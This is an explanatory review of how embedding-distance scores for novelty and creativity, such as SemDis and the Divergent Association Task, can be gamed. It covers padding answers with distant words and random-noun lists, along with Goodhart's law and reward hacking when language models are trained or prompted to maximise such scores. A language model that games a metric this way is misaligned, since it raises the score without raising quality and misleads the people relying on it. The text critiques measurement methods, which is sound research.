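# How easily embedding-distance measures of novelty and creativity can be gamed

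## What embedding-distance scores measure and what gaming them means

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, a text or an image so that similar items get similar lists. A computer can calculate how far apart two embeddings are, and many researchers now treat this distance as a measure of novelty or even of creativity. Psychologists use it to score people's answers to creativity tests. Machine learning researchers use the same kind of calculation to rank research ideas, steer searches for new designs and train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, by rewarding more varied answers. The appeal is largely practical. As *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) explains, human raters disagree about what counts as creative and often have to score thousands of responses by hand.

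Measuring the distance between two embeddings takes little computation and is repeatable. But a large distance does not necessarily indicate useful originality, since noise, irrelevance and deliberate tricks can also increase it.

### From words to distances

Word embeddings are based on the observation that words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Beaty and Johnson point out that "hammer" shares many contexts with "nail" but few with "tissue". One family of methods counts how often each word occurs in each document of a large collection, then compresses the resulting table into a few hundred numbers per word, called a vector. Another trains a model to predict which words occur near each other and uses the numbers it learned for each word as the vector. Neither method requires anyone to enter definitions. For whole sentences, developers usually take a language model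 and train it further on pairs of texts, so that the vectors of matching texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart. The 24 models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) use between 384 and 4,096 numbers for each text.

The standard comparison uses the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. For vectors x and y,

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

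cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and |x| is the length of x. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Creativity researchers call it semantic distance when the vectors stand for words or texts and they want a stand-in for difference in meaning.

Embedding distance has known faults as a stand-in for difference in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two long sentences about scholarship funding that are identical except that one contains the extra words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96. Negating one of them, which reverses its meaning, raised the similarity to 0.98. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, warn that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, encodes how common a word is as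 well as what it means, so a list of rare nouns can score higher just because the words are rare.

### From distances to a score

An embedding-distance score measures how far an output is from a reference. The simplest reference is the prompt, meaning the question or object the output responds to. Another is earlier work, where the score might be the distance to the closest existing item or the average distance to the closest few (nearest-neighbour novelty). Both scores measure novelty, meaning how much an output differs from a stated comparison set. The choice of set matters because an answer can be far from its prompt and still be centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) recounts the philosopher Margaret Boden's related distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new in all of history.

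The remaining common score has no outside reference at all. It takes a set of n outputs, computes the distance for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and averages them. This mean pairwise distance measures diversity, or how much the members of a set differ from one another. Ten famous inventions from ten industries would have plenty of it and no novelty. (Some methods for training language models use a determinant instead, which corresponds to the volume that the vectors span.)

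Suppose three answers to a question have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). All have length one, so the cosine distance between two answers is one minus their dot product. The distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 between B and C, for a mean of 0.53. Replacing B with D = (−0.6, −0.8), an item unrelated to the question, gives distances of 1.6 between A and D, 1.8 between C and D, and 1 between A and C. The mean rises to 1.47 because D is farther from the other two answers than B was, and no step of the calculation measures whether an answer is good.

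That is nearly as high as the score can go. The mean pairwise distance of n vectors cannot exceed n/(n − 1), because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so the maximum for three vectors is 1.5. Real embeddings rarely point in such opposite directions. A more realistic bad item would be at right angles to both A and C, in a third dimension, and give a mean of 1, which is still almost double the original score. One bad item has less effect as the set grows, since each item is in 2/n of the pairs, but in a set of ten it still affects a fifth of them.

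### The half of creativity that distance leaves out

Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, quotes psychology's standard definition from Runco and Jaeger (2012): "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Other authors write "novelty" for originality, and "usefulness", "value" or "appropriateness" for effectiveness. This section uses "appropriateness" to mean how well an output fits its task or context. Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters may be entirely new and nobody would call it creative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Kant had already allowed that "there can be original nonsense".

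Several scholars dispute the value half of the definition. The psychologist Robert Weisberg would drop it because judgements of value change over the years, and judgements of creativity would then change with them. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. They argue that the device may still be creative, even though it is bad even as a torture device.

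These objections do little to support distance as a measure of creativity, though, because their proponents replace value with another condition. Weisberg asks for intentional novelty, and Hills and Bird require that the thing was produced in the right way. Both conditions concern the process, which the angle between two finished products doesn't measure. Abraham would replace "useful" with "satisfying", but keeps a second condition because rare responses can also come from ignorance, randomness or delusion. Creativity researchers gave this reason as early as 1955.

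In a 2018 experiment by Heinen and Johnson, people saw a noun and replied with a verb, under instructions to give a common, creative or random answer. Beaty and Johnson report that semantic distance was lowest for the common answers, higher for the creative ones and highest for the random ones, so ranking answers by raw distance puts the random ones on top. The result also partly supports the measure. People who tried to be creative kept their answers appropriate without being told to, and within that group's ordinary range, from common to creative, greater distance went with more creativity.

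### Why the same distance means different things

A cosine value is specific to the model that produced the vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied simple models of the kind that recommend films or products, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Tripling the first entry of every item vector and dividing the first entry of every user vector by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves the two items to (3, 1) and (3, −1), where their cosine distance is only 0.2. Under one of the two training objectives that Steck and colleagues analysed, the data do not determine which scaling is right, and one permissible scaling gives every pair of different items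 a similarity of zero. They expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the general warning. If training holds every vector at length one, as it does for most modern sentence embeddings, the vectors cannot be freely rescaled. Scaling them to length one only after training does not prevent the problem. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is exactly half the squared straight-line distance, so the two measures agree about which items are closest.

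Experiments give this defence some support. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 simple similarity measures on 19 embedding models. On the ten models whose vectors spread evenly over many directions, the best alternative outperformed cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with the reference labels. On the nine whose vectors are concentrated in a few directions, the margin was 0.055. Most of the models trained for similarity were in the evenly spread group.

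Cosine is a reasonable choice within a good model, but its values don't necessarily carry over to another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A cosine near 0.8 matched an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with the strictest model and 84.5% with the most lenient. Yet the models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations with human judgement between 0.813 and 0.864. The models therefore differ mostly in scale, and Tacheny removes much of this difference by fitting, for each model, an increasing curve that converts cosine into human ratings. Some disagreement about order remains, with two models ranking two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the models.

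A mean distance of 0.6 in one paper and 0.3 in another may describe equally varied outputs if the papers used different embedding models. Rankings are more reliable than raw scores, but rankings by mean distance are less reliable than rankings of single distances. Stretching the scale unevenly keeps individual pairs in the same order but can reverse the order of two sets ranked by their means. A researcher can also raise the scores by choosing a model that spreads texts farther apart, without improving any of the outputs.

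### Goodhart's law

That last manoeuvre is a small case of a general problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) opens with the law's usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes that version and lists four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant, two of which matter most for distance scores.

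Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score correlates imperfectly with quality. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a better team than one who picks at random, but a worse one than the heights suggest. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which a score equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then adds, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality, or half a point if the variances are equal. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves quality by less than the scores rise, but never lowers it on average.

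Extremal Goodhart is worse because optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which the score tracked quality, to where the two have a different relation or none. Distance scores seem exposed to this, because the random answers in Heinen and Johnson's experiment scored at the far end of the scale. The harm depends on how often huge errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the size of the rare, extreme gaps between measure and goal determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or actively damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to cases where goal and error depend on each other, and find that this dependence doesn't change the kind of effect as long as extremes are rare in both.

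### Measuring, selecting and training

Gaming a score means raising it without raising the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not this is intentional. How much gaming to expect depends on how people use the score.

The mildest use is a single measurement, where a program computes the distance after someone answers a question and the score has no effect on the answer. Respondents who know the formula may still cheat, but those who don't will mostly give the kind of answers researchers tested the measure on.

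Best-of-n selection, in which a program generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, makes errors in the measure more likely to affect the result. Suppose one output in a thousand is gibberish that lies farther away in embedding space than anything sensible. A single output will be gibberish 0.1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of a thousand will be gibberish about 63% of the time, even though the generator is no worse than before.

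Training goes further because it changes the generator. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the next builds on it, so a model can end up producing outputs it would almost never have produced before training. Learning to exploit a flaw in the reward during training is usually called reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues compared selection (best-of-n) with training. To avoid paying people for ratings, they used one large reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, to stand in for the true judge. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. For best-of-n the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's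 and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Training moved much farther from the original model to get the same effect, but when the true score was plotted against the imitation's score, training reached a higher peak than selection did.

Those imitations were learned predictors of human preference. Cosine distance is a cruder measure with no component for quality, so the curve may have the same shape here but might peak at a different point.

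### Gameable scores can still be informative

One successful trick does not show that a score is worthless. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, the "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy serves the true goal worse than the base policy did. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among human drivers, so speed is a sensible proxy, but a controller that maximises average speed can lengthen commutes. On this definition, every hackable proxy carries information under the base policy, which distinguishes it from a reward that is unrelated to the goal.

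The definition also makes it less interesting to show merely that a score can be gamed. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier work in which a proxy was unhackable only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, a standard that practically no measure meets. It is more useful to know how strongly a distance score tracks quality when nobody is optimizing for it, how little effort it takes to break that link, and how far quality then falls. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the stronger the correlation under ordinary behaviour, the less a designer has to hold the trained system close to its original behaviour to guarantee an improvement.

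A score can be easy to game and still predict how well language models do at creative writing. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) examined a test that asks for a list of unrelated nouns and scores it by mean pairwise distance. A short algorithm that just picks words with distant vectors beat the average human and the average language model. Yet of the tests they compared, this one best predicted language models' creative writing performance.

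## Scoring unusual uses for everyday objects

In the Alternative (or Alternate) Uses Task, people try to think of creative uses for an everyday object such as a brick, a rope or a box, usually with two or three minutes per object. The psychologist J. P. Guilford described the task in the 1960s as a measure of divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas in answer to an open question. It is now one of the most widely used creativity tests.

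The simplest way to score an unusual-uses test is to count a person's answers, which measures productivity but not quality. Another is to count the answers that nobody else gave. Forthmann, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?*, give the example of four people listing uses for a knife. All four suggest using it as a weapon, so nobody gets a point for that idea. Only one suggests using it as a cake server, and that person gets a point. If a fifth person also suggested a cake server, the point would be lost, so a person's score depends on who else took the test.

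Many researchers therefore rely on human judgement. A few raters, often students with brief training, mark every answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). Raters can judge appropriateness as well as novelty. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) told their raters to give the lowest mark to common uses and to confusing or illogical ones. But rating is slow, and tired raters become less consistent.

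Computing the distance between the object and the answer avoids the labour, and the score doesn't depend on who else is in the sample. Early results were modest. In *Scoring Divergent Thinking Tests by Computer With a Semantics-Based Algorithm*, Beketayev and Runco (2016) collected uses for a toothbrush, a tyre and a spoon from 250 people. Their program measured how far apart each person's ideas lay in 12 networks of word associations, and adjusted the result for how common the ideas were. This score correlated at only 0.36 with the traditional one based on rarity. They thought the traditional score was probably the better measure of originality, and suggested calling theirs "semantic distance" instead.

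### How SemDis computes a score

SemDis, the online tool that Beaty and Johnson released in 2020, made distance scoring easy for psychologists. Suppose someone asked for uses of a box answers "a playhouse for cats". The program first removes punctuation and, if the researcher chooses, filler words such as "a" and "for". It doesn't correct spelling and skips words it doesn't recognise, so researchers either fix misspellings by hand or leave those words unscored. Beaty and Johnson also removed the object's own name from the answers, since repeating "box" could distort the distance.

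Two words remain, "playhouse" and "cats", and the program must combine their vectors into one. Beaty and Johnson chose to multiply the vectors entry by entry, so that (0.5, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.3) become (0.2, −0.06), instead of using the more obvious method of adding them. Earlier research had found that multiplied vectors matched human judgements of similarity better than added ones. The score is the cosine distance between the combined vector and the vector for "box".

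SemDis repeats the calculation with five embedding models. The models draw on different collections of text, including film subtitles, web pages, news, Wikipedia and school textbooks, and each collection has its own quirks. A researcher can average the five distances or use a statistical model to extract what they share.

### What the 80% refers to

In the first of their studies, Beaty and Johnson reported that semantic distance explained about 80% of the variance in human creativity ratings. The study had 171 adults list uses for a box and a rope, and four raters scored the answers. The 80% figure does not measure how well semantic distance predicts the rating of a single answer, though it is easy to misread that way.

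The calculation compared people using latent variables, which a statistical model infers from what several measurements share. One latent variable represented what the four raters' marks had in common across the two objects, and the other represented what the five models' distances had in common. The two correlated at 0.91, which is 0.83 when squared. In effect, this correlation estimates how strongly the two sets of scores would agree if both were free of measurement noise.

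Correcting for noise can raise a correlation substantially. If half the variance in each of two scores is noise, an observed correlation of 0.45 implies a correlation of 0.90 between the underlying quantities. In Beaty and Johnson's data, the correlations between one rater's marks and one model's distances for the same object ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, so the distances explained 4% to 32% of the variance in the marks.

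The 0.91 was also the highest of three results. The corresponding correlation was 0.75 in a second sample of 142 people and 0.45 in a third, where 133 people spent ten minutes coming up with uses for a brick. Yu, Beaty and colleagues later reanalysed all three datasets in *A mad method to assess idea novelty*. When they fitted the original kind of model, they sometimes got impossible results, such as correlations above 1, possibly because the model did not suit the data. They instead gave each person one combined score from the raters and one from each automatic method, and correlated those scores.

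| People | Objects | Correlation in Beaty and Johnson | SemDis method in Yu and colleagues | Most distant word only, in Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | box, rope | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 142 | box, rope | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 133 | brick | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On these figures, the SemDis method explains 37%, 28% and 16% of the variance in human ratings. Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task*, reanalysed data from 175 people who each thought of one use per object while in a brain scanner. They kept the 13 objects, out of 46, whose distance scores were most consistent with one another. They then used a simpler calculation, correlating average distance with average human rating. The correlation was 0.35, or about 12% of the variance, which they note is not corrected for measurement error.

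Beaty and Johnson told their raters to put novelty and remoteness first, which they acknowledge likely also raised the correlations. Raters who cared more about whether a use would work would presumably have agreed less with the program.

Even the lower figures show that distance is related to creativity when people take the test honestly. Beaty and Johnson found that people rated their own more distant ideas as more creative. Distance also rose over the ten minutes of the brick task, which matches the usual finding that people's later ideas are more original than their first.

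### How the length of an answer changes its score

People tend to rate longer answers as more creative. In Beaty and Johnson's first study, the number of words in an answer correlated at 0.41 with its average rating. Distance scores, however, can fall as answers get longer. Forthmann, Oyebade and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to demonstrate this for latent semantic analysis in *Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration*. Latent semantic analysis is the older method that builds word vectors from counts of words in documents, and "elaboration" means the amount of detail in an answer.

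According to Forthmann and colleagues' 2020 analysis, the bias appears whenever the values in at least one dimension of the word vectors do not average zero across the vocabulary. The vectors then tend to point slightly in the same direction. Adding several of them together reinforces this shared part, while the parts that distinguish the words point in different directions and build up more slowly. The combined vector for a long answer is therefore closer to the shared direction, and so closer to the vector for the object's name, which has the same shared part.

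Consider two answers for a brick, "sculpture" and "miniature sculpture of a sleeping cat". Without filler words they contain one word and four. Suppose that every word vector has length one, that the shared part makes up a fifth of its squared length, and that the remaining parts are all at right angles to one another. Any single word then has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to "brick", and the sum of n words has a similarity of

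0.2n / √(0.2n² + 0.8n)

The short answer gets a distance of 0.80 and the long one 0.68, even though none of the added words is closer to "brick" than "sculpture" is. A human rater would probably prefer the long answer, with the sleeping cat.

Removing filler words reduces the length bias because it shortens the answers, and Forthmann and colleagues' 2019 paper adds a correction based on simulations. Multiplying the word vectors, as SemDis does, changes the direction of the bias. When Beaty and Johnson added the vectors, word count correlated with distance at −0.25, and people with higher distance scores got lower creativity ratings. When they multiplied the vectors, the correlation with word count became +0.47.

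Beaty and Johnson present this as an improvement because the program now favours longer answers, as people do. But length still biases the scores, only in the opposite direction. Some of the better agreement with human raters may come from both scores rising with length.

Multiplying word vectors can also make scores zigzag with the number of words in an answer, peaking at even numbers, as the supplement to Yu and colleagues' paper, *Maximum Associative Distance*, describes. Their simulations with randomly chosen words produced the same pattern in GloVe, one of the embedding models in SemDis, but not in the four other vector spaces they tried. This happens because some positions in GloVe's vectors are negative for most words. In an extreme case, every word, including the object's name, would have the vector (5, −5, 5, −5, 5, −5). A one-word answer would then be at distance 0 from the object.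 Multiplying two such words makes every entry 25, which puts the answer at distance 1. A third word restores the alternating signs and brings the distance back to 0. Real vectors vary much more than this, but adding a word can still raise the score for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Yu and colleagues proposed measuring the distance from the object to each word in the answer and keeping only the largest, instead of combining the word vectors. For "breakdance platform" as a use for a box, the score is the distance between "box" and "breakdance". They argue that the creative part of an idea often lies in one key word, and that an idea made of two parts should be at least as creative as either part alone. As the table shows, scores from this method matched human ratings better than SemDis scores did in all three datasets.

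The scoring method that agreed best with raters on honest answers is also easy to game by adding words, which can raise a score but never lower it. Someone who writes "doorstop" for a brick could change it to "doorstop nebula" and get the full distance between "brick" and "nebula".

A similar problem affects the choice of which answers to count. Beaty and colleagues recommend methods such as scoring only each person's most distant answer per object, so that people don't get higher totals just by giving more answers. But a longer list still gives a person more chances at a high maximum. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each additional answer lowered a person's average distance by about 0.012 and raised the maximum by about 0.011. A nonsense answer is also likely to be the most distant one, and therefore the one that is scored.

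### Random answers and the limits of distance

Beaty and Johnson acknowledged the most basic weakness, that participants could "hack" the score by giving random words or words unrelated to the task. They advised researchers to screen the answers before scoring them, and noted that human rating does not require this step. Screening involves some of the labour that the program was supposed to save.

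In Heinen and Johnson's 2018 experiment, random verbs lay farthest from the nouns, which shows why the trick should work. Beaty and Johnson reanalysed ratings from two samples in that research, of 62 and 56 people. People whose verbs lay farther from the nouns received higher ratings for novelty (correlations of 0.73 and 0.95) and creativity (0.49 and 0.73), but lower ratings for appropriateness (−0.81 and −0.93). In these data, distance predicted poor fit about as well as it predicted novelty.

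The usual defence is that people who try to be creative also try to make sense, as Heinen and Johnson's participants did. That is a good reason to trust the score in a low-stakes study with cooperative volunteers, but not in admissions or hiring, where applicants have an incentive to learn how the scoring works.

Even among sincere answers, more distance stops raising creativity ratings at some point. In *A 'sweet spot' for creative ideation*, Orwig, Luchini and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,448 answers to the uses task without assuming a straight-line relationship. Human creativity ratings rose with distance until it reached somewhere between 0.9 and 1, then stopped rising. They found the same pattern in two other tasks, in which people asked questions or invented metaphors. A straight-line correlation hides this pattern because it averages the range where ratings rise with distance and the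 range where they no longer do.

### People against chatbots

These problems began to matter more when researchers used the task to compare people with chatbots, which phrase their answers differently. In spring 2023 Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of four objects. The chatbots were ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, ChatGPT running GPT-4, and Copy.ai, and each was tested in 11 sessions. Koivisto and Grassini scored the answers with SemDis and with six human raters, who did not know that some came from machines.

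Koivisto and Grassini had to adjust both the chatbots' instructions and their answers to make the distance scores comparable. Without a length limit, the chatbots wrote long answers, so the researchers told them to use one to three words, the typical length of a human answer. The chatbots also used the abbreviation "DIY" 14 times in 132 trials, while it appeared twice in the 1,024 human trials. "DIY cat bed" describes the same use of a box as "cat bed", but SemDis gave it a higher score, so the researchers deleted "DIY" by hand. They also deleted openings such as "Make a" and "Use as a".

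After this editing, the chatbots scored higher than people on both measures, with an average distance of 0.95 against 0.91 and an average human rating of 2.91 against 2.47. The human ratings are stronger evidence that the average chatbot answer was better, because the difference in distance falls within the range where Orwig and colleagues found that greater distance may no longer bring higher ratings.

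Human raters gave GPT-4 higher marks than the other two chatbots, while the distance scores showed no reliable difference between the three. Koivisto and Grassini suggest that GPT-4 combined ideas in more surprising ways, and give the example of a box as a "cat amusement park". Another chatbot and one of the human participants had suggested a "cat playhouse", which raters scored lower. Overall, distance scores and human ratings correlated at 0.55.

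Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, scored originality by distance alone. They compared 151 people with 151 sessions of GPT-4, and asked GPT-4 for as many answers as each person had given. The average distance for uses of a rope was 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for people, and for a fork it was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. They concluded that GPT-4 was more creative.

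Their data support only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4's answers were farther from the object names in one embedding model. They did not limit the length of the answers, and GPT-4's were more elaborate, so the gap may partly reflect phrasing. It may also reflect a real difference in creativity, since Koivisto and Grassini's raters preferred the chatbots' answers on average. The chatbots in both comparisons are long out of date, but the "DIY" example still shows that a habit of phrasing can raise every answer's distance and look like a difference in creativity.

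### Training a scorer on human ratings

One response to these problems is to train a program to predict human ratings directly instead of using distance as the score. This idea is older than embeddings. Forthmann and Doebler's *Fifty years later and still working* revisits formulas that Paulus and colleagues derived in 1970 for another creativity test, the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking. The formulas used simple features of the text, such as word counts and average word length. More recently, Organisciak and colleagues (2023) trained programs to score the uses task.

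In principle, this approach addresses the main defect of distance measures. If human raters give low marks to irrelevant answers, a trained scorer can learn to do the same. It can also learn that a distant word is a good sign in one answer and a bad sign in another, which no fixed distance formula can do.

Whether a trained scorer withstands deliberate tricks depends largely on the answers in its training data, and honest test-takers rarely write nonsense. Hubert and colleagues discarded only 0.96% of the human answers to the uses task as incomprehensible or contrary to the instructions. A scorer trained mostly on sincere answers may learn to tell a clever use from a dull one without learning how to score a string of random nouns. Testing it on more sincere answers would not reveal this weakness, even if it agreed closely with human raters. A better test would include padded answers, unrelated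 words and answers optimised against the scorer, with human raters marking the same set.

Trained scorers can also reproduce their raters' biases. A scorer trained on raters who prefer longer answers will score those answers higher, so padding might raise the score without adding a new idea. Optimising answers heavily against a trained scorer could also make its scores less reliable, as happened with the learned reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. A trained scorer is probably harder to fool than cosine distance, but it would still need testing against people or programs trying to fool it.

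### Test scores and creative achievement

Agreement with raters is useful only if the ratings measure something that matters outside the test. Beaty and Johnson cite long-term studies in which children who did well on Torrance's tests reported more creative accomplishments as adults. Their own data show a weaker link, especially for distance. In the sample of 171 people, questionnaires about creative hobbies and achievements correlated at 0.43 with human ratings of the uses task and at 0.21 with semantic distance. Distance accounted for about 4% of the variance in reported creative behaviour, compared with 18% for the human ratings.

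Scoring by the most distant word did not clearly solve this. In the same sample, Yu and colleagues found that these scores had a correlation of 0.23 with everyday creative activities, such as making a website, but no reliable correlation with a questionnaire about publicly recognised achievements.

In Beaty and Johnson's second sample, the correlations with creative behaviour were 0.16 for human ratings and 0.03 for distance, and neither differed reliably from zero. They point out that the participants were young students, who had had little time to achieve anything publicly. That may explain the weak correlations, but the sample still offers little evidence that either score predicts creative achievement.

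## Naming ten unrelated words

Much of the trouble with scoring unusual uses comes from phrasing, because a program has to turn a multi-word answer into a single vector. The Divergent Association Task avoids this by asking for single words. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) asked people for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible, in all their meanings and uses. The task gives no object for the answers to relate to, and the score is the mean pairwise distance between the words.

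The rules allow only single-word nouns, and forbid proper nouns and specialised vocabulary. People have four minutes and must think of the words on their own, without looking around the room. In pilot tests, people who looked around scored lower, because the objects on a desk tend to be related. Very specific words can inflate the score, which is why the rules forbid specialised vocabulary and the program counts only lowercase words from a common dictionary.

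### How the score works

The program keeps the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a few typing errors. The score is the mean cosine distance across the 21 possible pairs of those words, calculated from GloVe vectors and multiplied by 100.

Seven identical words would score 0, and seven words with perpendicular vectors would score 100. The average in the first sample was 78.4, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.216, or an angle of about 77.5 degrees between word vectors. Seven words cannot score above 116.7, because the mean pairwise distance between n vectors is at most n/(n − 1). Olson and colleagues give the theoretical maximum as 200, but that would require every pair of vectors to point in opposite directions, which is impossible with more than two vectors. In practice, most scores lie between 65 and 90, and almost none exceed 100.

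One participant's list scored 78, close to the average. These are the distances between its words, multiplied by 100:

| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | | | | |
| burger | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| feast | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| office | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| tree | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

Three pairs lower the average: bag and shoes, bee and tree, and burger and feast. A list that scored 95 (hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin) has no such pairs. A list of body parts scored 50.

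### The evidence from people

Olson and colleagues tested students in Melbourne and Montreal, and then 8,572 people from 98 countries who responded to a campaign by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. Most finished in about 90 seconds. Fifty of the students took the test twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated at 0.73, which is respectable for such a short test.

Olson and colleagues compared the score with older tests to find out whether it was related to creativity. These included the Alternative Uses Task and the Bridge-the-Associative-Gap Task, which shows two words, such as "giraffe" and "scarf", and asks for a third that relates to both, such as "neck". The correlations were positive but modest, though Olson and colleagues point out that they were generally at least as high as those between the older tests.

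Agreement with older creativity tests is weak support for the word test if those tests are poor predictors. Schapiro and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which scores on the uses task correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with people's own reports of creative achievement. The evidence connecting the word test to creative work therefore depends on two weak relationships, one between the word test and the older tests and another between the older tests and creative achievement.

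The score also depends on the embedding model. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *S-DAT*, rescored the same people's lists with a multilingual model from IBM. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.67, so changing the model reshuffled people about as much as retesting them two weeks later. Most of the correlations with other tests fell:

| Sample | Other test | GloVe score | IBM model score |
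|---|---|---|---|
| 141 students | originality of uses | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 285 students | originality of uses | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 355 people from the large sample | originality of uses, short version | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 141 students | finding a linking word | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 285 students | finding a linking word | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Haase and colleagues see an advantage in the last two rows. Finding a linking word requires one fitting answer, so a pure test of divergent thinking should not predict it well. But agreement with the uses task also fell, which this doesn't explain, so a newer embedding model is not necessarily better for this purpose.

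### From people to language models

The test is easy to give to language models because it needs no human raters and the instructions work as a prompt. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, gave it to five models and compared them with the 8,572 people. When GPT-4 was set to choose the most probable word at every step, its list scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of the people. GPT-3.5 scored 80.8, slightly above the human average. Chen and Ding concluded that GPT-4 "demonstrates advanced human-level creativity stably". Hubert and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 identical instructions and judged GPT-4 more creative on this test and others.

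Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, reached a more cautious conclusion with a much larger comparison group of 100,000 people. They collected 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half. They argued that this "persistent gap" made it premature to fear that AI would soon replace creative professionals.

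The gap was weak evidence for that conclusion because it was between a model's average score and the scores of people selected for scoring high. It also appears to have closed. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models and found that GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7 with GloVe, above the 95th percentile of 88.45 that Haase and colleagues report for Olson's large sample.

Some of these comparisons did not hold models to the same rules as people. Olson and colleagues banned specialised vocabulary to prevent inflated scores, but Chen and Ding left this rule out of their prompt, as did Schapiro and colleagues. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, follows Chen and Ding's prompt. How much the missing rule raises scores is unclear, but GPT-5.4 used the word "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists at one setting.

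Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues kept the rule and, as a check, also asked each model simply to "make a list of 10 words". Every model scored higher with the proper instructions, which the researchers took as evidence that the models were doing the task. The check shows that the models respond to the request for different words, but not that meeting the request takes creativity.

### Random nouns and prompts to maximise the score

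Scoring randomly chosen words is a simple way to check whether the task requires creativity. Chen and Ding drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and found that these lists outscored most people and most models. They mentioned this result only briefly and still considered the test informative about models.

Nakajima and colleagues based their case against the test mainly on random nouns. They drew 500 random lists from WordNet and compared them with lists from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They scored all the lists with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model built for sentences, because they distrusted GloVe's treatment of rare words. No model family beat the random lists at any temperature they tried (temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words).

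Nakajima and colleagues also asked the models for ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining how the scoring works. Most model families scored higher with this prompt than with the normal instructions. They concluded that the test rewards random sampling and familiarity with the test instead of isolating creative ability.

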